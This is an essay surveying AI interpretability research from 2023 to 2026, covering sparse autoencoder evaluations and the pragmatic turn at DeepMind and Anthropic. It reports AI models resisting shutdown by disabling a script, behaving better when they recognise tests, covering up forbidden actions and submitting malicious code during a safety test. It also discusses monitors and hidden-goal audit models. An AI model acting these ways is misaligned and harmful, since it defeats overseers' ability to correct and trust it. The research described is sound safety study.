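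In 2026 OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

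The two companies instead agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra work on interpretability but thought it looked a lot like "contract work".

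Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, on terms closer to those of an independent inspection. It will publish two reports, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's job is to help OpenAI fix its models, which may well do more for safety in the short run but gives outsiders less to check.

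### How customers may change the choice of problems

Customers will tend to pay to fix faults they can see. A company finds out that its chatbot has invented a legal case when somebody complains, and it can count how often this happens before and after a fix. A model that hides its aims and behaves well gives nobody a reason to complain. It would also be hard to show a customer that a tool for detecting such models works, since there may be no confirmed case to test it on. If researchers work on what sells, they will probably spend more time on hallucinations and less on deception, even though deception is the main reason many safety researchers took up interpretability.

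Goodfire's investors add to this pressure. A company valued at $1.25 billion eventually needs large revenues, and basic research with no buyer has to compete with work for paying customers. Goodfire's most capable researchers may also be the ones customers most want. The company says it believes in basic research, and its funding gives it several years to pursue it, but investors may be less patient if sales disappoint.

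Demand from customers could also improve the research. Academic researchers can publish an interesting map of a model's features without showing that anyone can use it. A customer who wants fewer hallucinations will ask whether the method works and whether something cheaper would work as well. A good demonstration can mislead customers, but their questions still give researchers a reason to compare their tools with simple alternatives.

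After its systems caused real breaches, which endangered others and embarrassed the company, OpenAI approached Goodfire for help. This suggests that the demand for safety and the demand for better products may overlap more as AI agents become more capable. More such incidents would give companies a commercial reason to pay for research into why models misbehave. They would have less reason to prepare for failures that have not happened yet, so grants would do more good funding that preparation than funding debugging work that companies already want to buy.

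## Sparse autoencoders and the standards used to judge them

For about a year after sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in 2023, researchers published very little on whether a cheaper method would work as well, a question that customers paying for interpretability can ask. The main standards were how accurately an SAE reconstructed a model's activations and how readable its features were. In early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks, and the simple methods usually did better.

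### How an SAE works

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns the activations, a, into features, f. The second half, the decoder, turns f into the approximation â:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction, the pattern of activations that one feature stands for. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the loss given earlier, ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where λ‖f‖₁ is the sparsity term.

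Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, with the directions (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for chair and (−0.5, −0.87) for bread. The SAE uses these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, its constants are zero, and λ is 0.1. When the text is about a chair, a is (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes −0.5 for cat, 1 for chair and −0.5 for bread, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds a exactly, so the entire loss of 0.1 comes from the sparsity term.

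When the text is about a cat and a chair, a is the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives 0.5 for each, and the decoder produces a pattern half the right size. The error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35. An SAE therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

Training can also find the wrong concepts. Suppose the SAE had a fourth feature for "cat and chair together", with the direction (0.5, 0.87). Using that feature alone would rebuild a exactly, at a loss of 0.1. Even a perfect encoder that used the separate cat and chair features would have a loss of 0.2. If cats and chairs often appear together, training may favour the combined feature, even if the network represents them as separate concepts. Sharkey and colleagues describe several problems of this kind and warn that sparsity becomes a poor guide to interpretability when training optimises for it strongly enough.

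The sparsity term also shrinks features that should be active. In the chair example, lowering the feature from 1 to 0.95 cuts the loss from 0.1 to 0.0975. Later designs avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their size, or by keeping only the k largest.

### The rush from 2023 to 2024

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., September 2023) applied SAEs to small language models. The MATS fellowship and two safety funders supported some of the team. The next month, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported interpretable features for things like DNA sequences and legal language in a very small model. In May 2024, its *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with many paying users. This result answered the worry that the method would fail at scale.

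OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Their paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), first posted in June 2024, came with code, a full set of SAEs for the small model GPT-2 and a tool for browsing features. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, another set of SAEs, in July 2024, and another group released a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 in October. The website Neuronpedia offered automatically written labels for many of the features. By January 2025, according to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs and their close relatives were the most popular way to break a network into parts without choosing the concepts in advance.

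A follow-up paper needed little compute. With an open-source library, a researcher could train an SAE with 73,728 features on a model of 2 billion parameters in about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU, and anyone using the SAEs in Gemma Scope could skip the training. One common project was to change the encoder or the penalty and show that the new version reconstructed activations better with the same number of active features. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that earlier work had focused extensively on such improvements. These problems were doable and had a clear score, but nobody knew how good the score had to be for an SAE to be useful.

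### What the early measures missed

Another common score, "loss recovered", measures how well a language model works when a researcher replaces one layer's activations with the SAE's version. A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. If L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the SAE's version, and L_zero its loss when the researcher sets the whole layer to zero, then

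loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

If the three losses are 2, 3 and 13, the SAE recovers 91% of the loss. Even a poor approximation can score above 90%, because the score compares it with setting a whole layer to zero, which wrecks the model.

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, suggested judging SAEs instead by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as one with the SAE inserted. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best he knew of was the GPT-4 SAE, at 10%. In one early project, an SAE raised GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to almost 3.6, which is roughly the difference between a model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 410 million. Studying how features in different layers interact requires several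 SAEs at once, which may raise the loss even more.

The conversion to compute is rough. Reconstruction is also weak evidence of usefulness, because an SAE could lose a lot of information and still contain the feature a researcher needs, or rebuild activations very well and lack that feature.

The other main evidence was examples of text that activated a feature. Because there were thousands of features, researchers had a language model describe each one, then tested how well a model could use the description to predict where the feature would be active. A feature that responds only to the word "the" can score very well on this test even though researchers learn little about the network from it.

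Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that averaging these scores can also mislead. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 readable features that are each active on one word in 100,000, and 100 unreadable features that are each active on one word in ten. Then 99% of its features are readable, but about 99% of the features active on a typical word are unreadable.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. By these scores, features from the random copies of the larger models were about as easy to describe as features from the real ones. A random network still responds to each word in a distinct, consistent way, so an SAE can find features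 for individual words. When the researchers gave each word a new random pattern every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

But in the later layers of the trained models, the features responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features from the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few. So the SAEs had probably picked up something the trained models had learned, but the usual score did not measure it. Anthropic had made a similar comparison in 2023 with a one-layer model, and the trained version did clearly better. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in their small models, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

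In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. This is worrying for safety research because a feature for deception might be active only rarely.

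In a second experiment, on real language models, they gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They did equally well on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, such as changing a model's answer about which country Paris is in but not its answer about which language people speak there (0.73 against 0.72).

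"Slightly" understates how far the directions could move. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A direction can meet this limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, so these SAEs could learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. The experiment is good evidence that the standard scores are too easy to achieve, but not that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

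### Comparisons with simple methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on 500 concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models and SAEs from Gemma Scope. In the detection task, each method had to tell whether a passage contained a concept. Its score was the chance that it rated a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In the steering task, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them made the whole score zero.

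| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few extra weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

"Difference in means" takes the average activations on passages with the concept and subtracts the average on passages without it. It needs only a few lines of code and beat SAEs at both tasks. Even a classifier that used only word counts, and none of the model's activations, was much better at detection than SAE features chosen by their labels.

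The last two rows suggest that the labels were a large part of the problem. When the researchers used examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least some of the result. But anyone with enough examples to pick a good feature also has enough to train a probe, which was slightly better at detection. Picking features this way did not improve steering.

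In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They labelled features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-scoring matches and excluded rare tags, while AxBench drew its concepts from a general list. Their result shows that some features steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. They also describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

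Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection more broadly, with 113 datasets on subjects ranging from grammar to front-page headlines. They simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset, picks the one that does best on practice data, and uses it on new data. They ran this procedure with five ordinary methods, then again with probes built from SAE features as an extra option, which should have improved the results if SAEs were useful. The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data fell slightly.

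This design prevents the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the one with the best final score, which will often beat a single ordinary probe by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes with very few training examples, with one class much rarer than the other, or with some labels wrong. They expected SAEs to help in these conditions, but the SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the SAE probes generally did worse than an ordinary probe.

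A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes early results that looked promising for SAEs. Each time, the advantage disappeared once the team found a strong enough simple method to compare with. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so bias against SAEs is unlikely to explain the results.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a similar result on a safety problem, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into breaking its rules). They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks and some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous instruction in capital letters. They expected probes using only a few SAE features to do best on the new prompts, because these should ignore irrelevant details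 of the training data.

Instead, the SAE probes generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe, which scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, and a probe using a single feature could not fit even the training data. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information, since a linear probe trained on their reconstructed activations scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations.

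The ordinary probe was so good that this test could never have shown an advantage for SAEs. It could have shown them doing equally well, but they did worse. Smith and colleagues found this disheartening, but the result alone was not enough to change their plans. Similar findings from other teams on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models persuaded them to give SAE research lower priority. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it.

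### The case for SAEs

Each of these comparisons started with a concept chosen in advance, but defenders of SAEs think the method is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected the data, which also stopped the ordinary probe from relying on this difference. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

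SAEs have also revealed unexpected things about models. Some features indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question, which may help explain why it sometimes invents an answer. In one audit exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other teams to discover it, which SAEs helped them do. Here too a simple method did well, because the teams had access to the model's training documents and could find obviously suspicious ones with an ordinary search by meaning. A real model with a hidden goal might not come with such documents, so SAEs could have a bigger advantage there, but nobody has shown this.

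Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate its models. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them valuable for studying behaviour that matters for safety, but unwieldy. A normal SAE analyses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With 50 active features per token, an answer of 400 tokens gives a researcher 20,000 feature activations to read, many of them about grammar or wording. Der and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each answer before training the SAE, which would cut the 20,000 feature activations to 50.

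In one example, a chatbot wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. A normal SAE mostly showed features for digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature in the new kind of SAE was for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the new SAE's features as a description of a text 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out the right text from ten (74% correct, against 95% for the normal SAE). These tests compare two kinds of SAE, so they don't show whether either is better than having a language model read the conversation.

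Other researchers are replacing SAEs with similar methods such as transcoders, which predict the output of part of the network instead of reconstructing its input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found transcoder features significantly more readable than SAE features. Given the experiments with random networks, readability alone is not a strong reason to switch.

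### How long the correction took

In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, both from 2024. In one, SAE features were worse than single neurons at separating facts about geography. In the other, SAEs were worse than existing methods at making a model forget dangerous biology. Before either paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) proposed better ways to evaluate SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found that GPT-2 performed 10% worse with SAEs trained for the task and 40% worse with SAEs trained on general text.

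| Date | Work | Months since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Makelov and colleagues propose stricter evaluations | 8 |
| September and October 2024 | First two failures on practical tasks | 12–13 |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues test 500 concepts; Heap and colleagues test random networks | 16 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues test 113 datasets | 17 |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues report their results and give SAEs lower priority | 18 |

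The first serious negative test on a practical task therefore came about a year after the first enthusiasm, and broad tests took a few months more. Many of the people who ran these tests had helped to build SAEs. Neel Nanda co-wrote the evaluation paper, the paper on the 113 datasets and the DeepMind report. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had designed two popular kinds of SAE, co-wrote the 113-dataset paper and the DeepMind report. The Stanford team behind AxBench had less reason to defend SAEs, because its benchmark included a new method of its own that did much better than they did. But the team got advice from Nanda on choosing SAE features, and the DeepMind team, which had good reason to defend SAEs, reached a similar conclusion.

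Nanda's team has since said it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it spent much of its time on SAEs. It had hoped SAEs would make almost any activation interpretable, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether they could. The team now thinks it would have made much faster progress by using proxy tasks instead of measuring reconstruction and sparsity. It still considers SAEs a powerful tool for finding unexpected things, but not useful enough to justify the work the field had put into them.

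A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector might score perfectly on models that write "I should lie now" and miss one that plans its lies less openly. A new method may also lose to established ones at first and overtake them later. But a loss on a practical task, unlike a slightly lower reconstruction error, gives researchers something specific to explain. After the harmful-prompt test, Smith and colleagues could ask whether the SAEs lacked the right features, whether harmful intent was too vague a concept, or whether the features were capturing accidental patterns in the data.

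Crowding probably slowed the first tests of SAEs against simpler methods and sped up the later ones. During the first year, a researcher could get a publishable result by improving a score that everyone already accepted, while a comparison with a linear probe risked showing that SAEs were unnecessary. Linear probes and prompting were already in common use in 2023, so the companies, which had their own SAEs, could have run such comparisons well before 2025. Outsiders had to wait longer for good SAEs on capable models. Once Gemma Scope appeared, AxBench followed in only about six months, and several teams could then check each other's conclusions. A small field might never have produced free SAEs of that quality, or enough teams to make the negative results convincing.

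AxBench, the study of 113 datasets and the DeepMind report all used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so the three tests were not fully independent. A flaw in those SAEs could have affected all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their main experiments on Llama 3.1 with SAEs from another group, and Smith and colleagues did so by retraining some of their SAEs.

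## Google DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

Many researchers took up mechanistic interpretability hoping to reverse-engineer a whole model. If they understood every computation in a network, they could confirm that it had no hidden aims, which they can't do by testing it. Disappointing results with SAEs made that goal look remote. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave it up during 2025, and by December 2026 Anthropic's team had also shifted toward problems it could help with soon.

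### Amodei's case for urgency

In April 2025, a month after the DeepMind team reported its poor results with SAEs, Amodei wrote that interpretability was close to a breakthrough. He was encouraged by recent work on "circuits", groups of features that act together. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers had traced only a few circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

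Dario Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Developers would scan a model, correct any fault through training, and scan it again. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to remain totally ignorant of how such systems work. By his own forecasts, the scan would probably come several years too late. He wanted more researchers to work on interpretability. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

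Urgency is a good reason to work on interpretability only if the work will be ready in time. If powerful AI is two years away, a method that needs ten years is a poor choice for most researchers, while a partial method that works next year may be a good one. So Amodei's argument also supports the more modest research that both companies later chose.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably. He had gone from thinking interpretability had a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal" to thinking it had a high chance of being a medium one. He also thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

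These two bets can be worth about the same. Suppose complete reverse-engineering has a 5% chance of succeeding and would halve the risk of a disaster, while partial tools have a 50% chance of working and would cut the risk by 5%. Either bet would then reduce the risk by 2.5% on average. In a field with hundreds of researchers, it probably makes sense for some to work on each.

Nanda's team explained its new approach in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team changed direction partly because models had become capable enough to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, such as recognising a test and acting differently in it. It also changed because the field's most useful results had come from a very incomplete understanding of the models. The team suspects that networks have some readable structure behind their main behaviour, along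 with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers had made progress on the readable structure but little on the rest.

The team now starts from a long-term safety goal and looks for a proxy task it can measure on today's models. It still allows projects that start from curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything. The check can be as simple as predicting how a change to the model will affect its behaviour. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

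In one project, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda had thought this might be a sign of danger, but the model's chain of thought showed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let the computer shut down. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the project without examining the model's activations. Another group later found that some coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

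### The hidden 8%

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend. The model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference:

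v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then reran the tests, replacing the model's activations a with a − cv, where c sets the strength of the change. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the model now misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this problem, while an "incredibly stupid" method had worked. SAEs did no better than the simple subtraction, though researchers had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

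The 8% is not a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It may be too low, because the model could still recognise some tests, or too high, if v also contained something related to bad behaviour, so that subtracting v made the model act worse. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but recommends checking for it. Either way, the result gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the original 0%.

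The team also chose the example because it illustrates the new approach so well. It shows that a simple method can fix an urgent problem, but not how often simple methods will be enough. The team accepts that some of the field should continue with basic science, and admits it can't easily tell whether too many people work on complete reverse-engineering. But it thinks the next researcher should usually choose something more practical.

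The team acknowledges that much of what it now recommends is not mechanistic interpretability. The shutdown project, for example, did not involve the network's internals. A researcher could therefore leave mechanistic interpretability while keeping the same job on a team with the same name, and a headcount would not show the change.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic described its own change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly worked on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the previous year it had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also planned to study how models think at other levels of detail.

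One reason was that reading a model's chain of thought might stop being a reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For the same reason, the rule of trying simple methods first may work less well with later models. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confusion was obvious from what it wrote, but a later model might not write its confusion down.

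The other main reason was that models had begun to cause trouble. Lindsey mentions cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic then needed to find out what the model had been thinking. In one case, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. In replays of the test, the model attacked just as often when the institute told it that its target was a real, unrelated person, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Asking a model about its behaviour is not enough to explain cases like this.

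Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic has started to build monitors that use these translations and runs them while people use its models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They would need to be very accurate. If 10 conversations in a million involve hidden misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will correctly flag 9 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000.

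### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to make these translations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but uses a written description instead of a list of active features. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations a and writes a description of them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an approximation â. Training rewards the pair for making â close to a, so the verbalizer should learn to include the information the reconstructor needs to reconstruct a.

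Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, and they can read the descriptions instead of guessing what a feature means. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They helped diagnose worrying behaviour and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with NLAs did better than agents with other tools. Some agents with NLAs succeeded without access to the model's training data. This is encouraging because in the earlier audit exercise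 with SAEs, teams could find the hidden goal by searching the training documents.

But the training does not directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer and reconstructor both come to use the word "harbour" for activations that represent a suspected test. The reconstruction could be perfect, but a human reader would think the activations were about ships. The verbalizer could also add a plausible but false detail, and training would not penalise it if the reconstructor ignored it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer may describe things that are not in the activations, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. An NLA is therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses, but investigators need other evidence before acting on them.

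### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical of interpretability for years and left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. If everything they do could be explained briefly enough for a person to understand, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary that keeps only the main patterns will also miss the rare cases where safety failures often occur.

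Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with past disappointments. Researchers studying a 70-billion-parameter model spent months finding a group of components involved in a single task, but the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in a language model seemed to respond to one type of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used different text. Hendrycks and Hiscott want less mechanistic work and more study of patterns across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

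Hendrycks praised DeepMind's team for announcing its change openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He also blamed the field's culture, including excessive admiration for Chris Olah, for letting one approach dominate for so long.

Hendrycks was right to doubt complete reverse-engineering, and the method that worked on Sonnet 4.5 did use a pattern across many neurons. The argument from complexity is weaker against limited goals, such as learning whether a model recognises a test, which requires understanding only a small part of what the model does. "Dominant" is an exaggeration if it refers to safety research as a whole, since most papers and staff were in other areas. Many ambitious research programmes fail, so predicting failure is easier than showing that nobody should have tried. A better criticism is that researchers could have compared SAEs with simple methods a year earlier.

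### Does choosing for impact prevent deep science?

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, raised almost the opposite objection. Ngo thinks researchers who keep asking how their work will have an impact within ten years are less likely to make important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. In Ngo's view, much of AI safety has settled for small improvements and no longer tries to understand intelligence. Ngo later clarified that this was mainly a criticism of other parts of the field, and that pragmatic interpretability was considerably more principled.

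Another researcher replied that many people believe small improvements can substantially reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. Someone else pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had wanted to understand thinking, and that the field put this on hold when deep learning took over and people began to pursue measurable results.

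Nanda's team had anticipated much of Ngo's objection and thought it might be right. The team accepted that the most important insights may come from undirected research, but expected too many people to choose such research anyway because they enjoy it.

The disagreement depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive and whether partial safeguards can be enough. If dangerous AI is two years away, deep science will probably come too late. If it is fifteen years away, or if partial safeguards will certainly fail against it, a field that allows only 18 months for results will miss the deep science it most needs. Nobody knows which is true, so it would be unwise for every laboratory to adopt the same deadline.

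### Full understanding and usefulness

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in a personal capacity, comparing it to debugging software. An engineer who can inspect a program while it runs will usually find a fault much faster than one who can only try different inputs and guess. Similarly, if two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs, a detailed account of its computations could show which is right.

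A critic asked what full understanding would mean, since no human can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. A weaker goal is that a person with enough time could answer any particular question about the model, but to be certain of the answer, they would still have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than today's tools do, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. Experiments that take networks apart can also give misleading results. When a researcher switches off one component, others sometimes compensate, so an important part can look useless.

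These are good objections to any promise of certainty, but Gao's comparison mostly holds, because engineers can benefit from a debugger without understanding the whole program. The critic liked most of the research Gao was defending and wanted it in the field's portfolio, partly because it might work better on future systems very different from today's. The two sides disagree more about how much interpretability can guarantee than about whether anyone should do the research.

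A 2026 essay makes a different complaint about pragmatic interpretability. The approach is meant to judge methods by two standards, what they teach researchers about the model and whether they improve some useful result, but the essay argues that it ends up applying only the second. Examining a network's internal workings is slow and resource-intensive, so methods that do it often lose to less demanding ones on usefulness. If researchers keep only the methods that win, they will abandon work that taught them something. The essay gives NLAs as an example of a method that may fail both standards, since they don't explain how a model works and their descriptions may be false.

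Nanda's team would reply that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher might think a model invents answers because it wrongly treats a name as familiar. They can then predict that suppressing the feature for familiar names will make the model admit ignorance more often. If the prediction holds, they have learned something about the model, even if changing the prompt would have reduced the false answers with less work. By the end of 2025, Lindsey's group at Anthropic had already found another compromise, which was to explore freely and use practical tasks mainly as a final check on its findings.

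This answers the essay in principle, but a company investigating a security breach will find it much easier to justify a tool that caught the problem than a correct prediction about names. Work on useful tools is therefore probably more likely to crowd out research aimed at understanding in the companies' daily work than in their published plans. Anthropic's new plan still includes basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

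### The return to neurons

While both companies were moving away from complete explanations, new research suggested that networks might be easier to read than almost anyone had thought. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped produce the early evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. Superposition is the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space.

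Much of it came from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer contained almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used broader concepts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. This was evidence against the idea that small networks save space by mixing unrelated concepts, which would have made the smaller versions harder to read.

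Cammarata also examined a language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model were interpretable.

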